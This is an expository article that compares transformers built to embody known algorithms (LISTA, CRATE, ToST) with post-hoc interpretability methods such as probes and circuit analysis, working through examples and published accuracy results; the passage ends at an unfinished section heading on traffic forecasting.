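# Building algorithms into transformers to make them interpretable, compared with analysing ordinary trained transformers

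## Two ways to learn what algorithm a transformer runs

Most of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Like other neural networks, a transformer is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. The constants in that arithmetic are called weights, and a training program adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The people who train a transformer know every operation it performs, but they generally do not know what algorithm those operations carry out. For example, a network that adds two numbers correctly may have learned to carry digits, or it may have memorised a table of sums, and researchers often cannot tell which from its answers alone.

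Researchers have used two approaches to learn what algorithm a transformer runs. Some choose an algorithm first and design the network so that each block has the form of one step of that algorithm, hoping the trained network will be easier to explain. Others train an ordinary transformer and then search its internals for whatever algorithm it learned.

### What a transformer block computes

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on there is one running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and researchers call it the residual stream. A standard layer, or block, makes two additions:

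h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Apart from some rescaling, the vector at any depth is therefore the original input vector plus everything the earlier components added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, treats this sum as central to the field because it lets a researcher isolate what one component contributed.

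Attention moves information between positions through several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, from the value and output matrices, which determine what it copies from there.

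The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the block's neurons. These formulas don't specify the role of any head or neuron. Those roles come from training and are recorded only in the weights.

### Built-in structure and post-hoc analysis

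Built-in structure is a constraint placed on the architecture or training rule before training to give parts of the network a prescribed role. Post-hoc analysis is the study of a trained network by people who did not design it to be analysed. Usage of "post-hoc" varies. For example, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reserves the term for explanations of individual predictions and treats the reverse-engineering of mechanisms as a separate category. Here the term covers both.

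*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for telling the two approaches apart. Under this test, a design is intrinsically interpretable if its interpretable parts lie on the path that computes the output, so that changing one directly changes the output. A concept bottleneck passes because it is a network that first predicts a set of named concepts and then bases its answer on those predictions alone. An external model that predicts the same concepts from a trained network's activations fails, because deleting the external model doesn't change the network's answers.

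The test is useful but limited. Every attention head of an ordinary transformer also lies on the path to the output. The bottleneck differs in having a description that came before training, and the test does not check whether that description still holds afterwards. This is a question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the network's computation and not only its outputs. Gao and colleagues credit built-in designs with a direct correspondence between explanation and behaviour. For designs that build in an algorithm, that correspondence depends on how training changes the constants. The oldest such design is small enough to show how.

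### Algorithm unrolling: ISTA and LISTA

Sparse coding is the problem of describing a signal x as a combination of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary. If the patterns are the columns of a matrix D, the code z lists how much of each pattern to use, and the standard formulation looks for the z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

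ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, solves this by repeating one update. Starting from z = 0, it takes a step of size α downhill on the reconstruction error and then shrinks every entry towards zero by αλ, stopping at zero if the entry would cross it:

z_next = shrink(z − αDᵀ(Dz − x), αλ)

The textbook step size is 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. L measures how sharply the reconstruction error can curve. With this step size the method converges to a minimum, though it may need many iterations.

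Algorithm unrolling turns a fixed number of these iterations into the layers of a network and learns some of the constants from data. Gregor and LeCun (2010) introduced the idea in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* with LISTA, or learned ISTA. They wrote the ISTA update as z_next = shrink(Wx + Sz, θ), where the dictionary and the step size determine the matrices W and S and the thresholds θ. LISTA keeps this form but trains W, S and θ to predict the optimal codes of sample inputs. On small patches of natural images, with 100 code entries, one LISTA iteration had a squared error of 1.50, against 21 for one iteration of FISTA, a faster variant of ISTA. FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA, and 35 when the code had 400 entries. LISTA can be this much faster because it only has to do well on inputs like those it trained on. Gregor and LeCun also warned that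 the trained network is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal code if it runs for more steps than it trained with.

An example with a single number shows what is fixed and what is free. If x = 3, D = 1 and λ = 1, the task is to minimise ½(z − 3)² + |z|. For positive z the slope is z − 3 + 1, which is zero at z = 2, so the answer is 2. With step size 0.5, the first update moves z from 0 to 1.5 and then shrinks it by 0.5, giving 1. The next two updates give 1.5 and 1.75, and each further update halves the remaining distance to 2. With step size 1, the textbook value here, a single layer reaches 2.

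The designer has fixed the order of operations (weigh, add, shrink) and the number of layers. LISTA's form leaves three numbers per layer to learn, W, S and θ, whereas ISTA would tie them to one step size by setting W = α, S = 1 − α and θ = α. Learning them separately allows other computations. For example, one layer with W = 2/3, S = 0 and θ = 0 gives the correct output of 2 when x = 3, without shrinking anything. When x = 0.5, it outputs 1/3, although the correct answer is 0. Training on varied inputs would expose this shortcut, but the architecture alone does not rule it out.

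Even with only the step size free, the trained constant need not be one with which ISTA works. A single layer starting from zero outputs 2α on this problem. If the training target is the minimiser, 2, training settles on α = 1. Suppose instead that the targets are the true signals behind the measurements, which the formula only approximates. A true value of 3 makes the best step 1.5, and a true value of 5 makes it 2.5. Repeating the same layer then gives:

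| Step size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.875 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Near the answer, each update multiplies the distance to 2 by 1 − α, so a constant step size α converges only if it is between 0 and 2. The layer with step size 2.5 outputs exactly 5, as it was trained to, but it is useless as a minimiser because the quantity ISTA is supposed to reduce rises from 4.5 to 7.

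Something like this happened in *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025), where ISTA with step sizes learned from true signals had the lowest final error of the methods compared but failed to minimise the original objective. The more accurate network was therefore a worse implementation of ISTA. In *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019) instead trained on the objective itself. Their learned steps also grew past 1/L, but they could explain why. When most entries of z are zero, the error has less curvature in the remaining directions, so a longer step is safe. They also proved that if a LISTA-type network converges to the minimiser, its deepest layers must reduce to ISTA with learned step sizes.

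A constant outside the textbook range doesn't always mean the algorithm is broken, either. In *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step*, Takabe and Wadayama (2020) unrolled plain gradient descent into 25 layers and trained only the step sizes. The learned steps zig-zagged between large and small values, a pattern they called "not intuitive or interpretable from conventional theory", but the network converged much faster than gradient descent with the best constant step. They then found that the steps closely matched a sequence derived from Chebyshev polynomials, a classical tool for keeping worst-case error small. For example, if the curvature of the problem ranges from 1 to 9, a constant step must stay below about 0.22. Three of the seven steps in a Chebyshev sequence exceed that limit, the largest being about 0.91, and would look wrong on their own. Yet the seven steps together cut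 the error at least 64-fold, while seven of the best constant steps guarantee a factor of not quite five. Every layer of the network was by design one step of gradient descent, but it still took new theory to explain the step sizes it learned.

Designers can leave more or less of an unrolled solver to training. Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Unfolding*, a review of the unrolling literature, distinguish four levels: learning the solver's step sizes and similar settings, learning the constants of the objective as well, adding learned corrections to each update, and replacing parts of the update with small neural networks. Each level trades some structural regularisation (limits on the functions a network can learn) for flexibility (the range of functions and internal computations open to training). The review also collects convergence theorems for LISTA. These show that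 good constants exist, but Shlezinger and colleagues note in a footnote that they don't guarantee ordinary training will find them. Researchers therefore still need to inspect the trained network, even when they have a proof about its architecture. The same is true of transformers designed along these lines, such as CRATE, whose blocks are derived from compression and sparse coding.

### Probes

An ordinary transformer has no prescribed algorithm to compare with, so researchers have to begin with a guess. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. To build one, a researcher runs the trained network on labelled inputs, such as words marked with their part of speech, and saves the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from those activations,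 without changing the network's own weights. The probe's accuracy on new inputs measures how well it can recover the property from that layer.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Later layers may never read the direction in which the probe found it, or the probe may have detected only something correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech.

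The one-number network with step size 0.5 also shows how a probe can mislead. Whatever the input, the network's first layer outputs exactly half of the final answer. A linear probe that multiplies this output by two will therefore predict the final answer without error, although the network needs several more layers to get close to it. Someone who took the probe's accuracy to mean that the network solves the problem in one layer would misidentify the algorithm, because the doubling happens in the probe.

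This problem gets worse as the probe gets more powerful. Davies and Khakzar (2024) describe the dispute in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. Linear probes miss whatever the network encodes nonlinearly, while a sufficiently flexible probe, given enough data, can memorise the task whatever network it reads from. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this memorisation. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. If the difference, called selectivity, is small, the probe's own capacity could account for its success. But control tasks detect only memorisation. The probe that multiplies by two would pass easily, because a single weight cannot fit random labels.

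Interventions go further by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. In amnesic probing, the researcher subtracts from each activation vector its component along the probe's direction and measures whether the network's behaviour suffers. If it does, the network relied on the removed information or on something else erased with it. Barez and colleagues caution that when behaviour does not suffer, the network may still hold a redundant copy of the information elsewhere. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation, or the part of it that a probe picks out, with its counterpart from a run on a different input, and tests whether the output changes accordingly.

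When there is a specific algorithm to test, an intervention can check its update rule. If the one-number network runs ISTA with step size 0.5, replacing the first layer's output with 3 should make the next layer output 2.5. A network that gives 2.5, and the predicted value for many other substitutions, is running that update. Matching the usual sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75 is weaker evidence, because a network could produce those numbers in other ways.

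### Circuits and the induction head

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. Circuit analysis looks for such subsets by intervening on one component or connection after another and discarding those whose replacement makes little difference. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. After the tokens A B C A B, the natural next token is C, and a transformer with an induction head gets there in two stages:

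1. In an earlier layer, a head attends from each position to the one before it and records what it finds. The position holding C now also carries the information "the token before me was B".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final B searches for positions that carry this mark. It finds C and copies it, which raises the probability of C as the next token.

The pair needs two layers because the mark must be in the residual stream before the second head can match on it. The mechanism works even for tokens that never occurred together in training. It is a simple form of in-context learning, which means solving a new task from examples in the input without changing the weights.

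Barez and colleagues recount how Olsson and others tested the explanation in 2022. In their models, induction heads formed during a narrow stretch of training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and in-context learning improved sharply over the same period. Because the timing could have been a coincidence, Olsson's team also changed the architecture, building the earlier head's contribution into the attention calculation itself. One-layer models, which otherwise never develop this form of in-context learning, then acquired it. This experiment used built-in structure to test a post-hoc explanation, and it is better evidence than any picture of where the heads attend. Kadem and Zheng review experiments in which very different attention patterns produced identical predictions, so a pattern that makes sense to a person may have little to do with what the network depends on.

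Few circuits are as tidy as this one. A complete account would show that the circuit is necessary (removing it destroys the behaviour) and sufficient (it reproduces the behaviour with everything else disabled). According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit rarely meets both conditions while staying small, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Redundancy is one obstacle. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has almost no effect, so both look unimportant. The method of removal also matters. Setting a head's output to zero can put later layers into states that never occur in normal operation, so some researchers substitute the head's average output instead.

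### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Claims that one network is more interpretable than another often use "interpretable" in different senses. In the unrolling literature, it usually means that each layer corresponds to an iteration of a known algorithm, so the vector between two layers is a provisional answer. LISTA has this property by construction, but for a code of 400 entries, its matrix S contains 160,000 learned numbers, and nobody can tell what the network will do by looking at them.

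A stricter meaning is that a person can read the whole computation like a short program. Some transformers come close to this because their designers restricted them to operations with equivalents in RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers compute.

"Interpretable" can also mean that single units have clear meanings, for example that a neuron responds only to quotation marks. Ordinary neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Training with most weights forced to zero produces units with clearer meanings, but it doesn't specify the algorithm they carry out. Davies and Khakzar make a related distinction between semantic interpretation, which concerns what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which concerns the operations it performs on those representations. A researcher can know what every unit represents without knowing how the network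 combines them.

A design can have one of these properties and lack the others, so evidence for one does not carry over. The same five questions apply to each of the cases that follow, whichever meaning its authors had in mind:

1. What did the designer fix before training?
2. What was training free to change?
3. Did anyone check the trained network against the algorithm, and by what means? Good accuracy on the task does not count, as the step size of 2.5 showed.
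4. What did the constraint cost in accuracy, speed or range of use, compared with an ordinary network?
5. What does post-hoc analysis of an ordinary network show on the same kind of task?

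## CRATE: a transformer derived from compression and sparse coding

LISTA unrolls an algorithm for one narrow problem. CRATE, short for coding rate transformer, extends the idea to a whole transformer. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) chose a quantity that they think a good internal representation should maximise, wrote an algorithm that increases it in small steps, and turned each step into a layer. The network has attention heads and a per-position block like any other transformer, but far fewer free matrices. Yu and colleagues call it "mathematically fully interpretable". CRATE is a useful test of how much such a claim can mean, because other researchers have since re-examined the derivation and measured what the layers do.

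### The objective: sparse rate reduction

CRATE is designed to make each token vector lie close to one of a few subspaces by the last layer. A subspace is a flat set through the origin, such as a line or a plane, and p perpendicular unit vectors are enough to describe one with p dimensions. If those vectors are the columns of a matrix Uₖ, then for a token vector z, Uₖᵀz lists the coordinates of the part of z that lies inside subspace k.

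Yu and colleagues measure compactness with the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits it takes to record a set of vectors to within a precision ε. For N tokens of d numbers each, stacked as the columns of a matrix Z, it is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZᵀZ)

The determinant is large when the vectors are long and point in many directions. A second rate, Rᶜ, projects the tokens onto each of K subspaces and adds up the cost of recording the projections:

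Rᶜ(Z) = Σₖ ½ log det(I + γMₖ), where Mₖ = (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) and γ = p/(Nε²)

Sparse rate reduction, the quantity to maximise, is

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

where ‖Z‖₀ counts the entries of Z that are not zero. A high score needs tokens that are spread out as a whole, compact within the subspaces, and mostly made of zeros.

Two tokens with two coordinates each show how the terms interact. Let the subspaces be the two axes and let ε² = ½. In bits, the rates are:

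| Tokens | R | Rᶜ | R − Rᶜ | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1.16 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) twice | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 4 |

Tokens on separate axes score best. Two identical tokens on one axis score lower because they are not spread out, and two tokens halfway between the axes score worst on every measure.

### From the objective to a transformer block

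The algorithm alternates between two moves. The first lowers Rᶜ by gradient descent, and the gradient is

∇Rᶜ = γ Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ (I + γMₖ)⁻¹

Mₖ is a table with one row and one column per token, and its entries measure how similar each pair of tokens looks inside subspace k. Inverting a matrix of that size for every subspace is expensive. When γMₖ is small, however, the inverse is close to I − γMₖ, and substituting this splits the gradient into two pieces:

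∇Rᶜ ≈ γ Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ − γ² Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZMₖ

The derivation then replaces Mₖ with softmax(Mₖ), where softmax is the function that turns match scores into weights in ordinary attention. In their textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) retell the derivation and give a practical reason for this step, which is that the sum of the raw scores grows with the length of the sequence and ruins the approximation of the inverse.

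With the softmax included, the second piece of the gradient is multi-head attention. Head k multiplies every token by Uₖᵀ, uses the result as the query, key and value, and multiplies the attention output by Uₖ to return to the full space. An ordinary head has separate query, key, value and output matrices.

If the subspaces together fill the whole space without overlapping, the first piece of the gradient is simply γZ. A descent step of size κ then gives

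Z_half = (1 − κγ)Z + κγ² Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ softmax(Mₖ)

Both the 2023 paper and the textbook derive this formula, but a page or two later they define the CRATE layer as Z plus the attention term, dropping the factor 1 − κγ in front of Z. Neither explains this change, which matters a great deal.

The second move deals with what remains of the objective, which is to raise R(Z) while making Z sparse. Computing the gradient of R would need another matrix inverse. Yu and colleagues avoid it by assuming a dictionary D with d patterns that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Multiplying by such a dictionary hardly changes the coding rate, so any sparse code that reproduces its input will have about the same R as the input. They therefore leave R out and look only for a sparse code, taking a single ISTA step that starts from the tokens themselves:

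Z_next = ReLU(Z_half + ηDᵀ(Z_half − DZ_half) − ηλ)

ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, replaces ISTA's usual shrinkage because the derivation also requires the codes to be non-negative. This block takes the place of the MLP.

The designers thus fixed the order of operations, the tying of the matrices and the number of layers. Training sets the Uₖ and D of every layer using the ordinary classification loss, which has no term for sparse rate reduction. Yu and colleagues describe a division of labour in which training learns a model of the data at each layer, and the forward pass optimises the representation given that model. Measurement is needed to tell whether the learned matrices behave like subspaces and dictionaries. Yu and colleagues found that the subspaces in their trained networks were roughly perpendicular to each other, more so in later layers.

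### Accuracy on ImageNet and the changes that raised it

The first tests were on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs to sort into 1,000 categories. The comparison was with ViT, the standard vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. Yu and colleagues reported these accuracies in 2023:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7 |
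| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2 |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5 |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4 |

They described this as very close to ViT, and at about 22 million parameters CRATE is only 1.6 points behind. It also did about as well as ViT-Small when they fine-tuned both on a dataset of flower species. But the smallest ViT beat the largest CRATE, which has more than thirteen times as many parameters. ViT's scores also depend heavily on how it was trained. The 2026 textbook reprints the 72.4 per cent for ViT-Small, but a few pages later gives 79.8 per cent for one of the same size in a comparison with a newer design.

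Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, took up the problem that CRATE hardly improved with size. They suspected the ISTA block, since an MLP has eight times as many parameters, and they made three changes to it:

1. They widened the dictionary so that it had several times more patterns than dimensions, computed a code A with two ISTA steps starting from zero, and passed on DA. This added 5.3 points.
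2. They used a second, independent matrix in place of D to turn the code back into token vectors. This added 2.0 points.
3. They added the block's input to its output, as ordinary transformers do.

Together the changes raised a Base model's accuracy by about eight points, from 68.5 per cent. With smaller image patches, the new model, CRATE-α, reached 83.2 per cent, compared with 79.5 for the best earlier CRATE, and the Large version reached 85.1. The loss of accuracy that was obvious in 2023 had mostly disappeared.

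Yang and colleagues maintain that the changes preserve the model's mathematical interpretability, which is hard to accept without qualification. The original objective rewards zeros in the tokens themselves, but after the first change the sparse code exists only inside the block, and the tokens that leave it are dense. ISTA picks A so that DA reproduces the input, but the second change introduces a different output matrix, which can map A to something unrelated to that input. After the third change, the block has the outline of a standard MLP, apart from the extra pass through D. Each change reduced structural regularisation and increased flexibility, and accuracy improved alongside.

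Yang and colleagues show that larger CRATE-α models separate objects from background better, without being trained to do so, and take this as evidence that the models are still interpretable. This property is useful, but it concerns what the network represents and doesn't establish whether each layer still carries out its step of the algorithm.

### The attention step can raise the rate it is meant to lower

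Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, worked out what happens when the layer omits the first piece of the gradient. The simplest case is one token with one coordinate z, one subspace, and γ = κ = 1, before the softmax comes in. Then Rᶜ is ½ log(1 + z²), using natural logarithms, and its slope is z/(1 + z²). At z = 0.5 the slope is 0.4, so a full gradient step moves z to 0.1. The other possible updates give:

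| Update | New z | Rᶜ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.112 |
| Exact gradient: z − z/(1 + z²) | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Both pieces of the approximation: z − z + z³ | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| Second piece only, as in CRATE: z + z³ | 0.625 | 0.165 |
| Second piece with its sign reversed: z − z³ | 0.375 | 0.066 |

Approximating the inverse changes the result only slightly, from 0.1 to 0.125. Dropping the first piece moves z in the wrong direction. The softmax doesn't correct this, because the attention weight for a single token is always 1, so the update doubles z from 0.5 to 1.

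The same thing happens with many tokens. Rᶜ is a sum of terms ½ log μ, where each μ is at least 1 and grows as the tokens spread out inside a subspace. When μ is near 1, log μ is roughly (μ − 1) − ½(μ − 1)². The first term increases with μ and the second decreases, so a descent step on the second term alone makes μ bigger. To confirm this, Hu and colleagues applied 12 layers of CRATE's attention update, including the softmax, to 196 random tokens with random perpendicular subspaces. Every layer raised Rᶜ, and they conclude that the step decompresses the tokens.

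The gap between the derivation and the network is even clearer when γ = κ = 1, the values that Hu and colleagues took from CRATE-Tiny. The factor 1 − κγ is then zero, so the derived step would replace each token with the output of attention, whereas the actual layer adds that output to the whole token.

Buchanan and colleagues partly answer this objection in their 2026 textbook, although they don't present the result as a reply to it. They study a network made only of CRATE's attention steps, with the plus sign and without the shrinking factor. They assume that each token consists of a signal in one subspace and weaker noise in the others, and they add a threshold that removes small attention weights. Under these conditions, they prove that every layer multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by the same factor greater than one.

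The two results are compatible, because the update improves the ratio by lengthening the signal without changing the noise. Suppose a token has length 2 inside its own subspace and 1 outside it, and a layer increases the first length to 3. Both the ratio and Rᶜ rise, because nothing has become smaller. But CRATE networks normally rescale the vectors before each operation. If the token is rescaled to length 1 both before and after the update, Rᶜ falls from 0.385 to 0.369. An attention step with the wrong sign can therefore still compress tokens relative to their length when normalisation follows it. This supports the architecture better than it supports the derivation, in which the step was supposed to reduce Rᶜ itself.

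### What the layers do at initialisation and during training

Yu and colleagues had checked their trained networks from the start. They ran 1,000 ImageNet images through CRATE-Small and plotted Rᶜ after each attention step and the share of non-zero entries after each ISTA step. Both fell with depth in most layers. The share of non-zero entries did not fall in the last layer, which they attributed to the classifier on top of it. Both measures were better in trained networks than in untrained ones.

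Hu and colleagues got different results with small CRATE models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny images. They computed the full objective with its sign reversed, λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ − R, so that lower is better. In a network with random weights, this measure fell almost steadily over the first nine of the twelve layers and then rose. This is surprisingly good given what the attention step does on its own, and they suspect that the ReLU in the ISTA block does some of the compressing. As training went on, however, the measure rose at nearly every layer, so the networks got worse at optimising the objective they were designed to optimise, even as they got better at classifying images. Hu and colleagues suggest that the random network compresses too much and discards information needed for the task, so training has to undo some of the compression.

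The two sets of measurements disagree about the effect of training, possibly because the datasets and model sizes differ, or because Yu and colleagues plotted two of the three terms separately and left out R. Neither set of curves shows what attention contributes in a trained network. Consecutive points on the Rᶜ plot are separated by an ISTA step as well as an attention step, and each layer has its own subspaces. A direct test would compute Rᶜ immediately before and after each attention step, using that layer's subspaces both times. Attention may not reduce Rᶜ after training, since the earlier network based on ISTA with learned step sizes also stopped minimising its original objective when it was trained on a different target.

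### Four versions of the attention step

The CRATE implementation that produced the published results also departs from the derivation in how it maps each head's output back to the full space. The derived formula uses the same matrices Uₖ that project into the subspaces, but Hu and colleagues point out that the implementation uses a free matrix W instead. With an arbitrary output matrix, an attention step can move the tokens in directions unrelated to the gradient of Rᶜ. Hu and colleagues write that this "contaminates the framework" and sacrifices its mathematical interpretability.

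To see how much these details matter, they compared four versions. CRATE-C (conceptual) follows the published formula with the tied output matrix. CRATE-N (negative) reverses the sign of the attention term so that it lowers Rᶜ, as in the last row of the scalar table. CRATE-T (transpose) uses the transpose of the tied output matrix, which adds no parameters and has no derivation. The fourth is CRATE as implemented, with W free. They also trained each version with sparse rate reduction as a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that favours better values of the objective at the last layer.

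| Version | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Gain from regulariser, CIFAR-10 (points) | Gain from regulariser, CIFAR-100 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | 76.87 | 43.40 | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| CRATE-N | 81.52 | 55.11 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| CRATE-T | 85.49 | 60.59 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| CRATE | 86.67 | 62.40 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Correcting the sign raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost 12 points, which supports the objective. But in the two best versions, the output matrix no longer comes from the derivation. CRATE-N, the version closest to the stated principle, is 7 points behind CRATE on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study and call for a closer look at what each component does.

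The regulariser helped every version on both datasets, though CRATE itself gained only 0.12 points on each. Hu and colleagues tried it because of an earlier experiment. They had trained 64 models with different settings to test whether models that scored better on the objective had a smaller gap between training and validation loss. For models of one width, the rank correlation was 0.445 on a scale from −1 to 1, the highest of the measures they tried. A simple measure based on how confidently the model classifies its training examples had a correlation of 0.415. The result cannot extend to ordinary transformers as it stands, because the objective needs a single matrix per head to define the subspaces.

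### What the authors mean by a white box

In an extended version of the 2023 paper, Yu and colleagues call a network a white box when "the motivation and structure of each network layer is well understood", meaning that each layer approximates a small improvement of some objective. CRATE partly meets this definition of a white-box design, since one can say where every operation came from, including the approximations. Understanding the design doesn't establish that the trained network improves the objective layer by layer, and still less that a person could read its matrices and predict its answers, although "fully interpretable" suggests both of these as well.

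Yu and colleagues also argue that a derivation gives designers a reason to prefer one change over another, whereas ordinary transformers came out of trial and error. They say that they chose the simplest construction at every stage, and that anyone may replace a part with another that plays the same role, as CRATE-N does.

A more successful example is ToST, the token statistics transformer, which Buchanan and colleagues present in the textbook. They replaced the coding rate with an upper bound whose gradient needs no matrix inverse, so the attention step can follow that gradient without dropping part of it. The objection to CRATE's sign does not apply, because this step subtracts from each token its components along the directions in which its group has little strength. It never compares tokens pair by pair, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the input, whereas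 in ordinary attention it grows with the square of the length. At about 22 million parameters, ToST reached 77.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 79.8 for ViT-Small. The theory therefore led to a design that engineers might want for its speed, regardless of its transparency.

### A language model with built-in sparse coding

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, asked whether building sparse coding into a language model makes its individual neurons easier to explain. They trained CRATE models with 1 to 12 layers to predict the next token of text, along with versions of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model) of the same depth and width. They restricted CRATE's attention to earlier tokens, as in GPT-2, and widened its ISTA block to four times the token dimension so that it had as many neurons as GPT-2's MLP. The code printed in the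 paper also gives attention a free output matrix, so this model departs from the derivation in the same way as the image classifier.

They scored neurons with an automated procedure that OpenAI had introduced and Anthropic had adapted:

1. They collected passages of text and recorded how strongly the neuron responded to each token.
2. One language model, Mistral-7B, read some of these passages with the responses and wrote a short explanation, such as "months followed by a year".
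3. A second model, LLaMA-2-7B, saw only the explanation and the text, and predicted the neuron's responses.
4. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual responses, which they averaged over neurons and layers, leaving out the last layer of the deeper models.

They used three variants of the test. One scores the predictions on a mix of random passages and those that excite the neuron most, and another on random passages only. The third, Anthropic's, uses very short passages. With correlations multiplied by 100, the results were:

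| Layers | Top and random: CRATE / GPT-2 | Random only: CRATE / GPT-2 | Anthropic: CRATE / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 / 4.2 | 6.95 / 1.95 | 11.35 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.57 | 8.43 / 1.37 | 11.23 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 / 5.4 | 6.36 / 3.14 | 10.4 / 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.34 | 5.12 / 2.67 | 8.88 / 8.65 |

The headline improvement of 103 per cent comes from the six-layer models on random passages, where the score rose from 3.14 to 6.36. A perfect explanation would score 100, so the correlation rose from almost none to slightly more. With one layer, GPT-2 scores higher on all three tests, and with twelve layers the models differ by less than half a point on two of the three. CRATE's advantage also varies by layer. In the six-layer models, GPT-2's first layer scored 13.7 on the mixed passages against 10.5 for CRATE's, and CRATE made up the difference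 in later layers.

Bai and Ma considered whether CRATE's neurons might be simpler because the model performs worse or has fewer parameters. CRATE's interpretability scores rose between an earlier and a later stage of training, which makes the first explanation less likely. The second is less likely because the twelve-layer CRATE still scored higher than the six-layer GPT-2 on all three interpretability tests, though by less than half a point on Anthropic's, when both models have about 81 million parameters. These checks don't show that sparse coding is the cause, since CRATE's attention also differs from GPT-2's.

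They also compared CRATE with sparse autoencoders, a post-hoc method. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained after the language model, that rewrites the model's activations as combinations of a few patterns from a large learned set. On GPT-2 models of up to three layers, the autoencoders' patterns scored below CRATE's neurons on the longer passages and above them on Anthropic's short ones. One clear advantage of CRATE is that researchers can change its neurons directly, because they are part of the computation. Changing a model's behaviour through an autoencoder introduces errors, because the autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly.

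Although CRATE is designed to produce sparsity, the activations that Bai and Ma scored were less sparse in CRATE than in GPT-2. They argue that GPT-2's sparse activations are an intermediate result and that its token vectors are not sparse at all. Early in training, CRATE had a strong tendency to become sparser from layer to layer, but this faded as training continued. Bai and Ma guess that the cause is overfitting to next-token prediction. Hu and colleagues saw a similar change in image classifiers.

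CRATE has more interpretable neurons than GPT-2 but predicts text less well. The three-layer CRATE had a loss of 3.46, against 3.11 for a three-layer GPT-2 with nearly the same number of parameters. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so GPT-2 typically gave that token about 1.4 times as much probability. The gap persists in larger models. Buchanan and colleagues report an average loss of 4.61 over four text collections for a CRATE with 60 million parameters, against 4.25 for a GPT-2 with 64 million. They acknowledge the gap and suggest that sparse rate reduction may be the wrong objective for sequences, since it doesn't account for how one token leads to the next.

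## A traffic-forecasting transformer derived from a graph algorithm

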